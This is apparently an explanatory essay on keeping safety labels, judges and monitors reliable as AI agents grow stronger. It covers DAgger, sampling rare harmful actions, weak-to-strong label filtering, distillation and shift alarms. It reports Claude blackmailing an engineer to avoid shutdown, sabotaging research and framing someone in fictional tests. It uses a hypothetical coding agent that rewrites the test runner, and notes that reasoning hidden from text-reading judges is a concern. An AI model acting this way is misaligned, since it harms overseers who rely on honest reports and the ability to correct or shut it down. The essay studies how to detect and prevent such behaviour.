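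DAgger's guarantee also requires that some single policy fit all the collected situations well, and that the number of rounds grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited data in each round. In the example, that means about 200 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. DAgger did better than earlier methods in two video games, where a crash does no damage. The expert was a person in a car racing game and a near-optimal planning program in *Super Mario Bros.*

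The expert can also choose some of the actions while the learner collects data. Ross and colleagues suggest this because an early learner makes many mistakes and visits situations that won't matter later. A developer could also do this to limit an untested system's control, but the guarantee holds only if the expert's average share of the actions shrinks towards zero. The expert must also name the right action, which a safety label may not do.

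### Fresh preferences for each new model

Language-model developers use a similar loop when they collect new preferences on each new model's responses. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week in the last stage of HH-RLHF, but only for helpfulness. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta collected preferences in weekly batches, with new comparisons from the latest chat model before the next round of training. It had found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on a new model's responses.

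More recent work at Anthropic relies heavily on models to write test situations and judge the results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. One problem was that Claude sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team mainly blames a gap in training coverage, since most of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chat without the tools that an agent uses.

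The team then had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and a language-model judge removed responses in which the assistant misbehaved. When the researchers filtered the responses with their existing preference model instead, the results were worse. They think this model had a poor sense of what good behaviour looked like in such situations. Fresh examples of the new behaviour were therefore not enough, because the existing preference model was unreliable on them.

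Judging may also become harder as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A judge who reads only the model's text may then miss why it acted as it did. This is part of why Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that read internal activity.

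### How many labels a rare action needs

If the weak policy takes a harmful action with probability 0.0001, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen labels include no example of it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A developer would need about 30,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once, and 100,000 to expect ten examples.

If the strong policy takes the action 1% of the time, 1,000 labels on its own behaviour would include about ten examples of it, and 300 would give a 95% chance of at least one. This takes 100 times fewer labels than sampling from the weaker policy, because the action's density ratio is 100.

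The density ratio is limited if even a small share of the labelled actions come from the strong policy. If a tenth do, every action is at least a tenth as common in the mixed data as in the strong policy's behaviour, so the ratio cannot exceed 10, even for an action that the weak policy never takes. For the coding agent that rewrites the test runner, the ratio falls from 40 to about 8. A classifier that gets every rewrite wrong would have an error rate of 4.9% on the mixed data, compared with 1% on the weak agent's data, so a developer is more likely to notice the problem. If further training changes the strong policy, the developer needs new samples to keep this limit.

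Sampling the strong policy doesn't help with an action that is rare for both policies. If the strong policy also takes the harmful action with probability 0.0001, a sample of 1,000 labelled actions has a 90% chance of containing no examples, even though the action would occur about 100 times in a million uses. Finding no examples in 1,000 labels rules out only rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Developers therefore also build situations meant to provoke rare behaviour, such as Anthropic's fictional dilemmas. These can supply training examples, but they don't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

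### Small steps with filtered labels

If people can't judge the strongest model directly, each model could instead teach a slightly stronger one. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) combines this idea with a filter for bad labels. The filter, called a trust function, is a small neural network trained on data with known answers. It uses the weak labeller's internal activity at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest scores. Unlike RAVEN, described earlier, which reweights labellers, a trust function accepts or rejects individual labels.

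In one experiment, Qwen3 models learned to solve chess puzzles. The smallest labeller, with 0.6B parameters, found the right move only 6.9% of the time, but about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. In the chain, each student became the labeller for the next larger model. The table shows the accuracy of the final 14B student.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered, from the 0.6B model | 38.1% |
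| Unfiltered, through the chain | 39.1% |
| Filtered, from the 0.6B model | 44.1% |
| Filtered, from the 8B model | 46.1% |
| Filtered, through the chain | 48.2% |
| Correct answers, same number of examples | 40.0% |

Filtered labels beat correct answers largely because the filter selects more useful puzzles. Training on the puzzles selected from the 0.6B model's labels, but with the official answers in place of its moves, gave 43.6% accuracy, almost the same as with its own moves. The official answers are also imperfect, since a chess engine often preferred the 0.6B model's supposedly wrong moves. But in another model family, OLMo2, a 13B student did worse with filtered labels (41.5%) than with correct answers (54.5%).

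The filter would probably be less useful for missing safety labels. It tends to keep easier chess puzzles, so for an agent's actions it might keep routine commands and discard the unfamiliar ones that most need labels. A trust function trained on one multiple-choice dataset worked on others, but it performed worse when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe a way to choose the cutoff so that no more than 10% of the accepted labels are likely to be wrong. This method requires a small set of correct labels from the new task, and in their example it kept only 16% of the labels.

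The chess chain also changed only the models and took its puzzles from the same source throughout. In a chain of coding agents, the actions would change too. Suppose one large jump between agents has a density ratio of 40 for rewriting the test runner, and the developer splits it into four steps with ratios of about 2.5 each. If every classifier copies the labels of the one before it, the four error bounds still multiply to about 40. Smaller steps help only if each stage corrects some mistakes, through new human labels, a good filter or the student's own knowledge. The developer also needs intermediate systems that are safe to run.

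### Transferring what the weak model learned

On-policy distillation from a weak teacher can make a student safer, but it can also pull a stronger student down to the teacher's level. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, avoid this by comparing the weak teacher with an earlier version of itself. Their method, Direct-OPD, scores each possible next token in the student's text by

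ln(weak model's probability after training) − ln(weak model's probability before training)

A positive score means training made the token more likely. The student learns to favour tokens with high scores, while a KL penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

The score can serve as a reward because of how reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works. At the ideal end of such training, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives back the reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. If α is the strength of the student's own KL penalty, its ideal policy is

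new probability ∝ old probability × (weak after/weak before)^(1/α)

Suppose safety training cuts the weak coding agent's probability of rewriting the test runner from 0.01 to 0.0001. With α = 1, the same change would cut the strong agent's probability from 0.40 to about 0.007. But if the weak agent never rewrote the test runner during training, the ratio for that action would reflect only how the training happened to generalise. The ratio might be close to 1, in which case the strong agent would hardly change.

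Feng and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5B model's score on the AIME 2024 contest from 28.5% to 51.3%. Transferring this change raised a 7B model's score from 56.7% to 63.1% and a 4B model's from 72.5% to 77.6%, although both already scored higher than the 1.5B teacher. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same teacher lowered the 7B model's score to about 50%.

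These results show that a weak model's training can improve a stronger model without new labels on the stronger model's responses, but not that safety training transfers equally well. A mathematical answer can be checked, whereas a safety reward usually comes from a judge, whose mistakes would transfer too. The stronger model also has to produce its own outputs during training. This is fairly harmless for written mathematics, but an agent has to carry out its commands to reach later states, so it needs a secure sandbox.

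### Alarms and abstention

A monitor can also signal that its labels may no longer apply. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an alarm that compares a safety classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier scores. The alarm uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the two sets in the share of scores below any given value. For example, if 95% of the old scores and 60% of the new ones are below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.35.

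The alarm detected 86.8% of the artificial shifts, after an average of about 40 inputs with the 100-score window. But most of the shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the test measured whether the scores changed, not whether the classifier became less accurate. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the alarm. The alarm could also miss the rewritten test runner, because the distribution of scores stays the same if the classifier gives rewrites the same low scores as ordinary edits.

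After an alarm, the classifier can abstain on uncertain inputs. Leong used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. The guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the labelled examples used for calibration. To correct for a shift, the method gives each calibration example a weight equal to its density ratio.

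This correction failed for three of the four classifiers. Leong estimated the ratios by training a simple model to distinguish old inputs from new ones by their embeddings. This model separated them perfectly, so every calibration example got the minimum weight, and the correction had no real effect. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the rate at which the sets contained the right label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this improvement only for shifts over time.

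Abstaining leaves cases unlabeled, so the developer still needs a capable judge for the difficult ones, or a cautious default such as treating them as unsafe.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

A model might not need labels on every possible action if it could learn why some actions are wrong. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and placing it in fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average share of cases in which it misbehaved.

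| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data differed a lot from the test, because a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave an opinion. The model trained on this data also did best overall on a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the test no longer detects the problem, even though most of it remains.

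Changing the subject was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, higher than after training on good actions in dilemmas similar to the test. The quality of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than how closely the examples resemble the test. This approach works only if the principles are sound and the model can already apply them when asked.

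Training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, lowering the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how well the techniques work as models become more capable.

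There is some evidence that safety training methods carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods and data to reduce ten known problems, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents used. However, Anthropic notes that the tests did not cover whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

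Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic in general, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this view, because their most obvious approach, training on cases like the test, also failed to generalise. But Lindsey's assessment is a reason not to assume that the success of the advice data will extend to every new kind of action. A developer who uses principles in place of missing labels still has to test the strong model in situations unlike its training, and needs someone who can judge its behaviour there.
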